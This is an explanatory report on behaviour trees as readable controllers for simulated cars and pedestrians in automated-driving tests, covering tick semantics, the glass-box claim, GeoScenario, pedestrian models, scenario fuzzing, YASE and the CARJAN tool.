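# Behaviour trees with live node status as explanations of simulated road agents' decisions

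## What is a behaviour tree, and why is it called a glass box?

A behaviour tree is a tree-structured program that selects what an agent does next. The agent may be a video game character, a robot, or a pedestrian, cyclist or car in a traffic simulation. Each leaf of the tree either tests something about the world or makes the agent act, and the nodes above the leaves determine which ones run and in what order. The whole tree runs again many times a second, so the choice of action keeps up with changes around the agent.

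Engineers often praise behaviour trees as readable, and some call models of this kind "glass boxes" because anyone can read the rules inside. This is attractive in road simulation because someone who sees a simulated pedestrian step out in front of an automated car wants to know why, and it seems they could find out by reading the program.

### Ticks, statuses and leaves

*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) explains how behaviour trees work, and most later work follows its account. *BTGenBot-2* (2026), which uses small language models to write behaviour trees, still repeats that account nearly unchanged.

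The root sends out a signal, called a tick, at regular intervals. The tick travels down the tree from left to right, and a node runs only if the tick reaches it. "Tick" can also mean one complete pass through the tree. A node that runs immediately reports a status to its parent: Success if it has achieved its goal, Failure if it cannot, or Running if it is still working. A node that gets no tick reports nothing and counts as Inactive.

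A leaf is either a condition node or an action node. A condition tests a proposition and returns Success or Failure within the same tick. An action issues a command, such as "walk to the far kerb", which may take hundreds of ticks to complete. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) points out that a condition is technically an action that never returns Running and changes nothing. Designers give it its own symbol, an oval, to make the drawing easier to read.

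The Running status makes the agent responsive. A walking action returns Running after each tick instead of keeping control until the walk is over. The next tick starts from the root, tests the conditions again on its way down, and may end at a different action. The walk stops as soon as ticks no longer reach it. Some early versions of behaviour trees had no Running status and let every action continue until it succeeded or failed. Colledanchise and Ögren call such trees non-reactive, and an agent using one would finish its current task before responding to a fire alarm.

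### Control nodes and the blackboard

The nodes between the root and the leaves are control nodes. A Sequence ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that does not succeed, so it suits steps that depend on one another. A Fallback, which some libraries call a "selector", ticks its children in the same order but stops at the first one that does not fail, so it suits alternatives, with the preferred one on the left. A Parallel node ticks all its children and counts the results against a threshold. A decorator has a single child and either changes that child's status or withholds ticks from it. One common decorator swaps Success and Failure, and another returns Failure once its child has been Running for too long.

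| Node | Returns Success | Returns Failure | Returns Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | if all children succeed | if a child fails | if a child returns Running |
| Fallback | if a child succeeds | if all children fail | if a child returns Running |
| Parallel, N children, threshold M | if at least M children succeed | if more than N − M children fail | otherwise |
| Decorator | by its own rule | by its own rule | by its own rule |
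| Condition | if the proposition is true | if it is false | never |
| Action | on completion | if it cannot complete | while at work |

In practice, most control nodes are Sequences or Fallbacks. Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Trees in Action*, collected 75 trees from 25 open-source robot projects and found that Sequences made up more than half of the control nodes and Parallels only 7%. They call "parallel" a misnomer because the node generalises Sequence and Fallback and need not run anything at the same time, though libraries differ on such details.

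A plain Sequence ticks its earlier children again on every pass, even if they have already succeeded, because the result of an earlier step can be undone. If a designer knows that this cannot happen, they can use a Sequence *with memory*, which skips the children that have succeeded until the whole Sequence finishes. Colledanchise and Ögren regard this as shorthand, because adding a few conditions to an ordinary tree has the same effect.

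Nodes pass only a status up the tree, so they exchange any richer information through the blackboard, a shared memory of named values. Robohub's *Introduction to behavior trees* (2021) gives the example of a robot searching a house, where one node takes the next room from a list and writes it to the blackboard, and the navigation node reads it from there. In the libraries that Ghzouli and colleagues examined, every named value on the blackboard is global, and both the tree and the rest of the system read and write these values at their own pace. The result of a condition may therefore depend on a value written by a distant branch or by software outside the tree, and the drawing of the tree doesn't show that dependency.

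### The crossing example

The tree below controls a pedestrian who wants to cross a road. It is an invention for illustration and comes from no simulator.

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── condition: a car arrives in under 4 seconds
│   └── action:    return to kerb
└── action:        cross
```

The condition divides the distance to the nearest approaching car by the car's speed. Suppose the car is 50 m away and travels at 10 m/s. One tick then goes as follows.

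1. The root is the Fallback. It ticks its first child, the Sequence.
2. The Sequence ticks the condition. The car needs 50 / 10 = 5 seconds, which is not under 4, so the condition returns Failure.
3. The Sequence stops there and returns Failure. "Return to kerb" gets no tick and stays Inactive.
4. The Fallback moves on to its second child and ticks "cross". The pedestrian starts to walk, and "cross" returns Running.
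5. The Fallback returns Running, and the tick is over.

The tree ticks ten times a second while the car holds its speed. Ten ticks later the car is 40 m away, or exactly 4 seconds, and the condition still fails. On the eleventh tick the car is 39 m away, or 3.9 seconds, and the condition succeeds. The Sequence then ticks "return to kerb", and the pedestrian turns round one second into the road. "Cross" has not failed, but it stops receiving ticks because the Fallback no longer reaches it.

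If the driver then brakes to 9 m/s, the arrival time rises to 4.3 seconds and the pedestrian turns round again. Colledanchise and Ögren call this flipping between actions "chattering", a known hazard of any controller that switches at a boundary.

Much of the tree's meaning depends on the order of the children. If "cross" were on the left, it would return Running on every tick, the Fallback would stop there, and the pedestrian would never apply its rule about cars. Colledanchise and Ögren build a tree of the same shape for the game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man avoids a ghost if one is close and otherwise eats pills.

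### The formal definition

For mathematical analysis, Colledanchise and Ögren define a behaviour tree, or any subtree of one, as a triple

$$\mathcal{T}_i = \{f_i, r_i, \Delta t\}.$$

Here $x$ stands for the state of the whole system, a list of $n$ numbers. The function $f_i$ takes the current state to the next one, $\Delta t$ is the time between ticks, and $r_i$ assigns to every state one of the statuses Running, Success or Failure. While the subtree is in charge, the system evolves by

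$$x_{k+1} = f_i(x_k), \qquad t_{k+1} = t_k + \Delta t.$$

The return function divides the state space into a running region $R_i$, a success region $S_i$ and a failure region $F_i$. A condition is a subtree whose running region is empty.

These regions determine how two subtrees combine. Under a Sequence of $\mathcal{T}_1$ and $\mathcal{T}_2$, the pair $(f_2, r_2)$ applies wherever $x$ lies in $S_1$, and $(f_1, r_1)$ applies everywhere else. Under a Fallback, $(f_2, r_2)$ applies wherever $x$ lies in $F_1$, and $(f_1, r_1)$ again applies everywhere else. Nesting these two-child compositions handles longer lists of children. A Parallel composition makes sense only if its children control separate parts of the state, since otherwise two updates could set the same variable to different values. Every composition produces a triple of the same form, so a designer can replace a single leaf with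 a whole subtree.

For the crossing example, let $d$ be the distance of the car and $v$ its speed. The condition $c$ succeeds on $S_c = \{x : d/v < 4\}$ and fails on the rest, $F_c$. Write $F_k$ for the states in which "return to kerb" fails. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, derive the failure region of a Sequence, which here comes to

$$F_{\text{seq}} = F_c \cup (S_c \cap F_k).$$

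"Cross" runs in exactly two cases. The first is when no car is close. The second, which is easy to miss in the drawing, is when a car is close but "return to kerb" fails, because a Fallback tries its next child when one fails.

Whether that happens depends on how the programmer wrote the action. Suppose the pedestrian is still on the kerb and a car is two seconds away. The pedestrian stays put if "return to kerb" returns Success when the pedestrian is already there, but walks into the road if it returns Failure. The tree looks the same in both versions. Colledanchise and Ögren make this point with a robot that must unlock a door. Their drawing doesn't show what "unlock door" returns when the door is already unlocked. They fix this by putting an explicit condition ("door unlocked?") next to the action under a Fallback of its own.

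The triple is also awkward for traffic. Since $x$ includes the car, the pedestrian's $f_i$ has to include the car's motion, which the pedestrian doesn't control. Ögren and Sprague's later version defines a tree as a pair $(u_i, r_i)$ of a controller and a return function, and leaves the world's dynamics outside the tree. In both versions the choice depends only on the current state, so anything the agent must remember, on the blackboard or elsewhere, has to count as part of $x$.

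### Origins and relatives

Behaviour trees come from video games, where designers had to switch characters between many activities and the state machines they used became hard to extend. It is uncertain who had the idea first, since much of it circulated in talks and blog posts, but Iovino and colleagues' survey singles out Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern's 2002 work and Damian Isla's 2005 talk on the game *Halo 2*. Mateas and Stern already had sequences of behaviours that succeed or fail, but no Running status. Robotics researchers took up the trees in two independent papers in 2012. (Requirements engineering has an unrelated technique of the same name.) By 2022 the trees were also used in software for road traffic. In *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications*, Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues (2022) list the self-driving platform Autoware and the driving simulator CARLA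 among the users of behaviour trees.

Behaviour trees were meant to improve on the finite-state machine, which consists of states and transitions. The agent is always in one state, and labelled arrows show which events move it to another. As a state machine, the crossing example would have two states, "crossing" and "returning", with an arrow each way. A machine this small is easy to follow, but if every state may have to give way to every other, *n* states need up to *n*(*n* − 1) arrows, or 90 for ten states. Removing a state means revising every arrow that touches it. Colledanchise and Ögren compare a transition to the old "goto" statement in programming, which jumps elsewhere and stays there, and a tick to a function call, which returns with a result. A tree stores no current state to jump from, and each tick determines the action again from the top.

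In principle, neither form can do more than the other, provided the tree may use internal variables. The choice depends on which is easier to build and maintain.

Decision trees look like behaviour trees but work differently. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then questions with a decision at the end of each path, and in machine learning an algorithm usually picks the questions and thresholds by fitting them to data. The leaves return no information, so the tree cannot detect that an action has failed and try another. Any decision tree can be converted into a behaviour tree in which every action always returns Running. The rules also tend to come from different sources. In the crossing example, a person chose the 4-second threshold and could be asked why, whereas a learned tree would use whatever threshold best split the training examples. This is only a difference in common practice,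 because researchers also generate behaviour trees by genetic programming and, as in *BTGenBot-2*, with language models.

### What "glass box" can mean

A glass-box model is one whose decision procedure a person can inspect directly, whereas a black box is known only by its inputs and outputs. Calling a behaviour tree a glass box can imply at least three things: that its procedure is open to inspection, that a person can follow it, and that it gives the true reasons for what the agent did. Writers tend not to separate these claims. For instance, *Graph-Based Orchestration of Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) lists verifiability, human readability and ease of visualisation side by side as advantages of the trees. But nobody could follow a tree with ten thousand nodes, even though it is open to inspection, and an easy-to-follow caption that another program writes after the event may be false.

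Inspection is the safest of these claims, but the drawing shows only part of the model. Ghzouli and colleagues found in their 2020 study that much of a tree's meaning sits in C++ or Python code inside the custom nodes, where the graphical tools cannot show it. Of the 1,850 nodes they counted, 1,228 were leaves, which projects must program themselves, so much of the drawing consists of labels for code. A determined reader can inspect that code too, unless a leaf contains a neural network. Ögren and Sprague describe ways to replace single actions or whole subtrees with learned controllers, and the resulting leaves are black boxes in an otherwise inspectable tree.

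In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) concede that readability is hard to quantify and often subjective, and use a count of graphical elements as a rough stand-in. By their formulas, a typical tree for a robot with four actions has 27 nodes and connecting lines in total, and a state machine that reacts equally well has 24. With ten actions, the tree has 69 and the state machine has 54, plus nine more arrows for each state that must be reachable from all the others. The tree is therefore less cluttered only once there are several such states. They also think that an operator would need more training to follow a tree, because the arrows out of a state machine's current state show everything that can happen next, whereas a tree's next tick may end anywhere. To help with this, they suggest software that highlights each node's status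 as the tree runs. They did not test operators, so this is expert judgement, but it is a criticism from researchers who on the whole favour trees.

The claim about true reasons is the strongest. A behaviour tree starts with an advantage here, because the structure shown on the screen is also what selects the action. Ögren and Sprague argue that an observer can find the running leaf and read upwards to the root to see why it runs. Their robot moves to an object to get near it, gets near it to grip it, and grips it to bring it to the goal. This reading works well because the designers built the tree backwards from its goals and gave each subtree a descriptive name.

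Reading upwards works less well in the crossing example, where the path from "cross" leads only to the Fallback. The pedestrian walked because the test for a close car failed, and that test is on the other branch. An observer who knows how Fallbacks work will find it. If the nodes are well named, the path from leaf to root gives the purpose of an action, but it may not include the circumstance that triggered the action.

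In *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, Bellone, Sell and Soe (2025) doubt that full transparency is practicable for automated driving as a whole. They still want it because, when a car makes a poor decision, a closed black box makes it very hard to tell whether the cause was a faulty measurement, a crude approximation, an unforeseen situation or a change in operating conditions. They distrust written explanations as a substitute because a language model can always produce an understandable account that doesn't reflect what the system did.

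Bellone and colleagues base their argument against a complete glass box on the layers of a driving system. At the bottom, classical controllers that hold a speed or a steering angle can be fully analysed mathematically. Interacting with other road users is harder than following a known path and depends on perception, where deep neural networks dominate because they work. Describing perception and route choice in the same detail as the low-level control would be computationally infeasible, and highly interpretable models such as rule systems may be too coarse for decisions in busy traffic. Bellone and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid, with interpretable models for high-level decisions such as lane changes, black boxes for perception, and as few black boxes as possible. Their position paper explains why a full glass box would be difficult, but it includes no experiments and does not measure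 how much performance such a system would sacrifice.

Simulated road agents avoid part of this difficulty because the simulator already holds the position and speed of every car and can pass these values directly to the pedestrian's tree, without a camera or neural network. The rules are still coarse, however. Real pedestrians also consider whether the driver has seen them, and a tree that included this would need more conditions, each of which would make it a little harder to follow.

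## How do behaviour trees drive simulated cars and pedestrians?

The tree in the crossing example has an action called "cross", but it does not specify how fast the pedestrian walks, what path they take, or how they avoid someone coming the other way. Several traffic simulators use a motion planner to work out these details. The behaviour tree selects a manoeuvre, such as crossing, stopping or changing lane, and the motion planner turns it into a path and a speed.

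Engineers build such agents mainly to test automated vehicles. The vehicle under test, often called the "ego" vehicle, runs its driving software in a simulated world, and the cars and pedestrians around it create the situations the software has to handle.

### Why the other traffic has to react

The simplest way to fill the simulated world is to give each road agent a fixed trajectory, a list of positions and times that an engineer draws by hand or takes from a recording of real traffic. In *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* ("ADS" stands for automated driving system), Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues (2022) explain why this fails in many tests.

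Suppose a car is meant to cut in 5 m ahead of the vehicle under test. A fixed trajectory achieves this only if the vehicle under test is where the engineer expected. If it has braked early, the other car changes lanes too far ahead to affect it. If it has driven slightly faster, the other car may hit its side in a collision that no driving software could have prevented. Adjusting the trajectory by hand only partly helps, because driving software often behaves slightly differently from run to run. The trajectory also fits only one road layout.

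Scenario languages such as the industry standard OpenSCENARIO add triggers. For example, a car can start to brake once the vehicle under test comes close. But these languages mostly specify what should happen and leave the movement to the simulator. The same scenario can therefore play out differently in two simulators, and some simulators assign a car a new position and speed that no real car could reach.

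Ordinary traffic models do react, but they are designed to avoid collisions, so testers have difficulty staging dangerous situations with them. Models learned from recorded traffic have a related problem because the recordings contain few serious driving mistakes. Testers need an agent that reacts and moves plausibly but can also drive badly on request.

### From the traffic state to a manoeuvre

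Queiroz and colleagues developed the Simulated Driver-Vehicle model at the University of Waterloo in Canada for this purpose. It extends GeoScenario, their language for describing traffic scenarios, and comes with an open-source server that connects to other simulators. The model treats driver and car as one object, without a steering wheel or pedals, and outputs its position, speed, acceleration and heading.

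*A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-Based Testing* (Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, describes a planning loop that each simulated car runs separately. In outline, one pass goes as follows.

1. The car reads the positions and speeds of the surrounding traffic from the simulator, within a simulated sensor range.
2. It projects this picture forward to the moment when its next plan will take effect, on the assumption that every other vehicle keeps its present velocity.
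3. It converts the picture into coordinates that follow the lane. One number, *s*, measures the distance along the centre line, and another, *d*, the distance to the side of it.
4. It ticks the behaviour tree, which selects a manoeuvre.
5. The motion planner computes a trajectory for that manoeuvre.

The lane coordinates simplify the later steps, since a car that stays in the middle of its lane has *d* = 0 even on a bend. Because of the second step, the tree's conditions test a short-range prediction, so a condition about a 5 m gap refers to the gap predicted for the start of the car's next plan. The loop's target rate in the 2022 implementation was three runs a second, at which a car moving at 14 m/s travels nearly 5 m between ticks.

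GeoScenario's *Behavior Layer*, a page of the project's documentation, contains a tree for ordinary driving. In plain words it reads:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── condition: the goal is within 35 m
│   └── manoeuvre: stop at the goal
├── Sequence
│   ├── condition: a red light is within 40 m
│   └── manoeuvre: stop at the light
├── Sequence
│   ├── condition: there is a vehicle ahead in the lane
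│   └── manoeuvre: follow it
└── manoeuvre: keep a speed of 10 m/s (± 10%)
```

This is a longer version of the crossing example, with special cases on the left and the default on the right. The order matters here too. If another car is already waiting at a red light, the condition about the light succeeds first, so the tree selects "stop at the light" rather than "follow". The motion planner then has to keep the two cars apart.

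Testers build such trees from a catalogue of ready-made conditions, each with parameters that they can change. A few examples show the range.

| Condition | Succeeds if | Default values |
|---|---|---|
| `can_lane_change` | there is room in the target lane | 20 m and 2 s |
| `approaching_intersection` | a regulated intersection lies ahead | within 30 m |
| `vehicle_yielding` | a vehicle has stopped at its stop line | within 1 m, at 0.01 m/s |
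| `aws_yield` | another vehicle has priority at an all-way stop | 5% chance of going first after a 5 s deadlock |
| `sim_time` | the simulation clock is within an interval | from 0 s, no upper limit |

Some entries in the catalogue don't fit the textbook definition of a condition. `aws_yield` is partly random, so the same traffic can produce different results. "Action conditions" do something, such as switching on a turn signal, and then return Success, although a condition by the usual definition changes nothing. The documentation also lists the test for a vehicle ahead twice, with default time limits of 5 seconds and 2 seconds, so readers have to check the code to find out exactly when the car starts to follow another.

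### Reusing a tree for another driver

A tester can insert a whole tree into another as a subtree and override individual nodes. To make a fast driver, GeoScenario takes the tree above and sets the speed in its last node to 16 m/s. A slow driver uses the same tree with that speed set to 10 m/s.

The same method produces dangerous drivers. Queiroz and colleagues wrote this tree for a car that cuts in on the vehicle under test from the lane to its left:

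```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── condition: 4 seconds have passed
│   ├── condition: the rear gap is 5 m (± 10%)
│   └── manoeuvre: cut in to the right, aiming to end
│                  5 m ahead and 3 m/s slower
└── subtree: ordinary driving at 14 m/s (± 10%)
```

The car drives normally and slightly above the speed limit until it is far enough ahead of the vehicle under test, then changes lanes. Because the lane change depends on that vehicle's actual position, the cut-in happens at the intended distance even if the vehicle has sped up or slowed down. A tester can make the driver more aggressive by changing the numbers, without changing the tree.

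### From a manoeuvre to motion

A manoeuvre such as "cut in" names a goal but not a path, and the motion planner finds the path in three steps.

The planner first works out where the manoeuvre could end. When parameters are given as ranges, it samples several values from each and combines them. For example, six speeds and three positions across the lane give 18 target states.

The planner then connects the car's current state to each target with two curves, one for *s* and one for *d*. Each curve is a polynomial of the fifth degree,

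$$p(t) = a_0 + a_1 t + a_2 t^2 + a_3 t^3 + a_4 t^4 + a_5 t^5.$$

Its six coefficients are just enough to match the position, speed and acceleration at both ends. Among all curves that do so, this one has the smallest total jerk, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes:

$$J = \int_0^T \dddot{p}(t)^2 \, dt.$$

The planner uses these curves because their low jerk makes driving smooth. A single trajectory lasts 2 to 5 seconds, and longer manoeuvres consist of several in sequence.

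In the last step, the planner discards every candidate that would cause a collision, leave the lane, reverse direction or exceed limits on acceleration and jerk. It ranks the rest by a weighted sum of penalties for missing the target time, driving slowly, straying from the lane centre, accelerating or jerking sharply, and passing close to other objects. Testers can set these weights separately for each node of the tree. For a cut-in, they lower the penalty for driving close to the vehicle under test, because the planner would otherwise avoid the manoeuvre.

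The tree therefore explains why the car is changing lanes but not why it follows one trajectory rather than another. The tree may also select a manoeuvre for which the planner finds no acceptable trajectory.

BTScenario, an earlier system, has no planner, so its tree sends commands straight to the controllers for speed and steering. Queiroz and colleagues object that such a car cannot find flexible, realistic routes around obstacles. Some experimental real cars have also used behaviour trees, including one from WATonomous, a student project at the University of Waterloo. Several researchers have proposed using trees to select manoeuvres inside a real car's driving system.

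### How well did the simulated cars perform?

In the first of four evaluations in the 2022 version of the paper, Queiroz and colleagues tried to model the 18 types of vehicle-to-vehicle situation in a catalogue of pre-crash scenarios from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They modelled all of them except one variant, in which a parked car makes a U-turn. Fixed trajectories were practical for only four types, while the other 14 required a car to adapt its path or speed as the scenario ran. One of the 18 ran correctly only after a change to the map, because the simulated cars could not otherwise break the road rules. On average, 93% of the tree nodes in a scenario also appeared in other scenarios, or 81% counting only nodes that ran.

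This is good evidence that the model can express many kinds of crash. But the developers judged the results themselves and compared the model with the older version of GeoScenario, not with other reactive models.

The second evaluation tested realism. Queiroz and colleagues used drone recordings of a busy junction in Waterloo and selected 100 vehicle trajectories. In each test they replaced one real car with a simulated one, while everyone else followed the recording. They then measured the average distance between the simulated car and the real one at matching times,

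$$d(T_1, T_2) = \frac{1}{|l|}\int_l \lVert T_1(t) - T_2(t) \rVert \, dt,$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two trajectories and $l$ is the period in which both exist.

With default settings, the average distance was 4.27 m. After calibration it fell to 1.24 m, and the match improved in 82 of the 100 cases. However, the calibration took each driver's speed, following gap, reaction time and stopping distance from the same trajectory used for the comparison. The 1.24 m average therefore shows how closely the model can imitate a driver whose habits are already known, and 4.27 m is the better guide for an unknown driver.

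In the third evaluation, the simulated car cut in on WISE ADS, the university's automated driving system, which can drive a real Lincoln MKZ. Cut-ins of this type accounted for 338,000 crashes in the US catalogue, or 6.69% of those involving light vehicles. Queiroz and colleagues varied the gap at which the car starts to change lanes, and its target distance and relative speed at the end of the lane change. The target distance can be negative, which means the two cars would overlap if WISE ADS did not brake.

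Whether WISE ADS crashed depended on the starting gap as well as the target distance. With a starting gap of 2 m and a target relative speed of −5 m/s, it did not crash when the target distance was −2 m, but it did at −5 m, despite making an emergency stop. With a starting gap of 5 m, it had enough time to avoid a crash at the same targets of −5 m and −5 m/s, but it crashed again when they were changed to −10 m and −10 m/s.

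The crashes are less informative about the quality of WISE ADS, because each followed a manoeuvre that made a collision certain unless the system braked, and Queiroz and colleagues did not compare its response with a good human driver's.

The last evaluation measured computing speed on an ordinary desktop processor. The target was to update every car's position 30 times a second. With collision checks switched on, the simulator met this target in 98% of updates with ten cars, 79% with 15 and 56% with 20. When the target was lowered to 20 updates a second, it almost always kept up with 15 cars. Even with 20 cars, nearly every planning cycle finished on time, so the trees were not the bottleneck. Queiroz and colleagues suggest using the full model only for cars that interact with the vehicle under test and giving the rest fixed trajectories.

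### Pedestrians: a tree and a set of forces

The Waterloo group applied the same division to pedestrians. *A Hierarchical Pedestrian Behavior Model to Generate Realistic Human Behavior* (Larter, Queiroz and colleagues, 2022) uses a tree to select a manoeuvre such as "enter crosswalk", "wait at crosswalk" or "return to crosswalk entrance". The last closely resembles "return to kerb" in the crossing example. A middle layer translates the manoeuvre into a point to walk to, a direction and a desired speed.

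An adapted social-force model then moves the pedestrian. Models of this kind treat walking as if physical forces were at work. The destination attracts the pedestrian, and other people and vehicles repel them. In the version that Larter and colleagues tested, which had no walls, the equation for pedestrian $i$ comes to

$$m_i \frac{d\mathbf{v}_i}{dt} = m_i \frac{v_i^0 \mathbf{e}_i^0 - \mathbf{v}_i}{\tau_i} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{people}} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{vehicles}}.$$

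Here $m_i$ is the pedestrian's mass, $\mathbf{v}_i$ their velocity, $v_i^0$ their desired speed, $\mathbf{e}_i^0$ their desired direction and $\tau_i$ the time they take to adjust. Suppose a pedestrian is standing still, wants to walk at 1.4 m/s and has an adjustment time of half a second. With nobody nearby, they initially accelerate at 1.4 / 0.5 = 2.8 m/s², and this acceleration shrinks as they approach the desired speed.

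In this model, the tree handles deliberate choices and the forces handle immediate reactions. If a car comes close, the pedestrian may veer away without any change in the tree.

Larter and colleagues wrote three interchangeable subtrees for the decision to cross at a signal. Cautious pedestrians start crossing only on green. Moderately aggressive ones also start on yellow if they can reach the other side before the signal turns red. The most aggressive ignore the signal and cross whenever no vehicle endangers them. Unlike the fast and slow cars, these pedestrians follow different rules from one another, so the difference is visible in the tree.

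To test the model, Larter and colleagues replaced real pedestrians in drone recordings with simulated ones, one at a time. At a large intersection with 198 pedestrians, the simulated pedestrian was on average 2.23 m from the real one. A baseline that moved at constant speed along straight lines between hand-chosen points was on average 5.45 m away. At a single crosswalk with 1,017 pedestrians, the model's average was 1.36 m.

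At the intersection, the simulated pedestrians chose the same crosswalk as the real ones in all 253 cases. When the signal was red or yellow, they made the same choice to cross or wait in 145 of 148 cases. In the other three cases, the real pedestrian waited through most of a red signal and then crossed once there were no more turning cars in the way. None of the three subtrees allowed for this behaviour.

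These results are weaker than they look because, for the evaluation, Larter and colleagues searched by hand for the settings that best matched each person's behaviour, although they state in their abstract that the model needs only routing information about each pedestrian. They also compiled the list of manoeuvres and conditions while working out how to reproduce the pedestrians in these recordings. The decision scores show that trees of this kind can describe what nearly all these people did, but they don't measure how often the model would correctly predict a new person's choice.

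The model represents pedestrians as points and omits age, posture, eye contact, gestures and errors of judgement, all of which matter when people cross roads. Larter and colleagues suggest adding some of these as more complex conditions or random noise, but warn that a longer list of conditions and manoeuvres may raise the risk of wrong decisions.

Realism is not always the aim of a safety test. In one demonstration, a pedestrian adjusts their speed to collide with an approaching car, whatever the car's initial position and speed. The instruction to collide is a parameter of the "keep in lane" manoeuvre, so someone who saw only the manoeuvre's name would think the pedestrian was just walking along.

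### Trees from recorded trajectories

People write the rules in the Waterloo models, whereas *Realistic Safety-critical Scenarios Search for Autonomous Driving System via Behavior Tree* (Zhang, Ming and colleagues, 2023) derives trees from recordings. The researchers built their tool, Matrix-Fuzzer, at the Chinese company Alibaba. It varies these trees to search for situations in which an automated vehicle fails.

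The conversion first cuts a recorded trajectory into segments, starting a new one wherever a smooth curve no longer fits the data closely enough. A segment with a large sideways shift becomes "change lane", and one with nearly constant speed becomes "cruise". Anything else becomes "follow log", which follows the recording. The tool then puts the segments into a tree in their original order. When Zhang and colleagues ran such trees on a public set of US traffic recordings, the cars were on average 0.69 m from their real positions along the road and 0.28 m across it.

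A tree derived from a recording describes what a driver did but not why. For example, a recorded car might cruise for 3.4 seconds and then change lanes, perhaps because of a slow lorry. The derived tree contains "cruise", "change lane" and a trigger at 3.4 seconds, but no condition about a lorry.

This matters less for the search, which needs only a few meaningful values to vary. For a cut-in, these are the speeds before and after the lane change, its duration and the sideways distance. Zhang and colleagues took the ranges for these values from real traffic. The tool runs a scenario, scores it and uses the score to select the next values. Its default method is Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far. For problems with ten or more variables, the tool switches to a genetic algorithm, which recombines the most successful scenarios.

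The scoring considers who was to blame for a collision, a question the WISE ADS crashes left open. A scenario gets a negative score if another road user behaves unreasonably, for instance by rear-ending the vehicle under test. Collisions score highly only if the vehicle under test was responsible. Zhang and colleagues compared Matrix-Fuzzer with AV-Fuzzer, an earlier tool that does not make this distinction, and with a plain search through a grid of values.

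| | Grid search | AV-Fuzzer | Matrix-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented cut-in:** scenarios run | 2,240 | 840 | 320 |
| dangerous | 92 | 39 | 149 |
| invalid | 1,534 | 659 | 104 |
| **Recorded cut-in:** scenarios run | 2,400 | 1,231 | 360 |
| dangerous | 91 | 42 | 150 |
| invalid | 1,183 | 742 | 117 |

Matrix-Fuzzer found more than three times as many dangerous scenarios as AV-Fuzzer in fewer than half the runs. It also produced a smaller share of invalid scenarios. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of at least 58% in both cases, but their counts for the recorded cut-in show a fall from 60% to 33%, a reduction of about 46%. Part of this advantage comes from the set-up, because they defined "invalid" themselves and only their tool tried to avoid invalid scenarios. The comparison supports the scoring method more than it supports behaviour trees, because all three searches used them.

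### Trees that do not depend on one simulator

Each of these systems ties its trees to its own software. *Yase*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Stuttgart (Bauer-Marquardt, 2025), instead uses behaviour trees as a common format between scenario languages and simulators. The idea comes from compilers, which translate many programming languages into one intermediate form and then into instructions for many processors. Connecting five scenario languages directly to four simulators would take 20 adapters, but with a shared format it takes nine.

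The YASE framework attaches conditions to actions as decorators, where GeoScenario gives them leaves of their own. Its model of a highway driver looks like this:

```
Fallback
├── [if the lane ahead is clear] follow lane
└── Fallback
    ├── [if the left lane is free]  change lane left
    ├── [if the right lane is free] change lane right
    └── follow the car ahead
```

YASE also adds a status, "SuccessRunning", to the usual three. An action returns it when it has achieved its purpose but can continue for as long as it gets ticks. This status is for actions with no natural end, such as following a lane. Suppose a Parallel node has one car change lanes while another follows its lane. If lane following always returned Running, the Parallel node could never finish, and if it returned Success, the car following its lane would get no more ticks and stop steering.

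Bauer-Marquardt first used these trees for a cut-in scenario from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. A slow car stays in the next lane until a faster one approaches from behind, then moves in front of it. Bauer-Marquardt varied the slow car's speed and the cut-in distance, and a simple stand-in for an automated vehicle began to crash at distances below 60 m. A larger experiment placed copies of the highway driver on an endless three-lane road with random traffic. Over 1,200 simulations, the car standing in for the vehicle under test covered 8.8 million km.

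Of those simulations, 839 ended in a collision and the other 361 reached the limit of ten simulated days. At least 468 of the collisions happened because the simulator placed a new car in a lane just as another car was moving into it, not because of the driver model's rules. Bauer-Marquardt believes nearly all the remaining crashes had the same cause, but the automatic analysis could not confirm this. Reading the driver's tree would not have exposed the fault, because the tree correctly showed the lane as free at the moment of the decision.

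The experiments support the claim that one set of building blocks can express test scenarios, drivers and whole streams of traffic. They are weaker evidence that the design doesn't depend on a particular simulator, because they all ran on Bauer-Marquardt's own simple highway simulator. The thesis also demonstrates the input side of the design with a translator for part of a newer OpenSCENARIO language.

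For debugging, YASE can print the tree as text, showing each node's current status and when it last received a tick. It colours the statuses of nodes that have just run. CARJAN displays the running tree graphically.

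## How does CARJAN show a road agent's decisions as they are made?

CARJAN is a tool for building traffic scenarios and watching the agents in them act. Its developers, who work at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), posted their paper in August 2025 and presented it in March 2026 at ICAART, a conference on agents and artificial intelligence. In *CARJAN*, Neis, Antakli and Klusch (2026) describe the tool as the first integrated way to generate and run scenarios with intelligent agents in the driving simulator CARLA. Users lay out a scenario in a visual editor, and behaviour trees control its pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. While the scenario runs, a component called LiveBehavior displays an agent's tree next to the simulated street.

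### The simulator and the agent framework

The name CARJAN combines CARLA and AJAN, the program that runs the behaviour trees. CARLA ("Car Learning to Act") is a simulator that researchers use to test automated driving systems. It is built on the Unreal game engine and simulates the streets, the vehicles and their physics, and the sensors of the vehicle under test. *HABIT* (2025) converted about 30,000 human movements from motion capture and video for use in CARLA and kept the 4,730 that suited traffic scenes. It then measured how severe the injuries from collisions would be and how often the driving systems braked unnecessarily.

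*HABIT* makes CARLA's pedestrians move more like people, whereas CARJAN deals with how they choose what to do. In *HAIL*, Antakli, Vozniak and colleagues (2021) complained that pedestrians in CARLA usually just followed a preset path. They knew that Unreal has its own behaviour trees, but thought it hard to program a pedestrian with foresight and personal needs in an ordinary tree. They therefore used AJAN to control pedestrians in OpenDS, a different driving simulator, which makes HAIL a forerunner of CARJAN.

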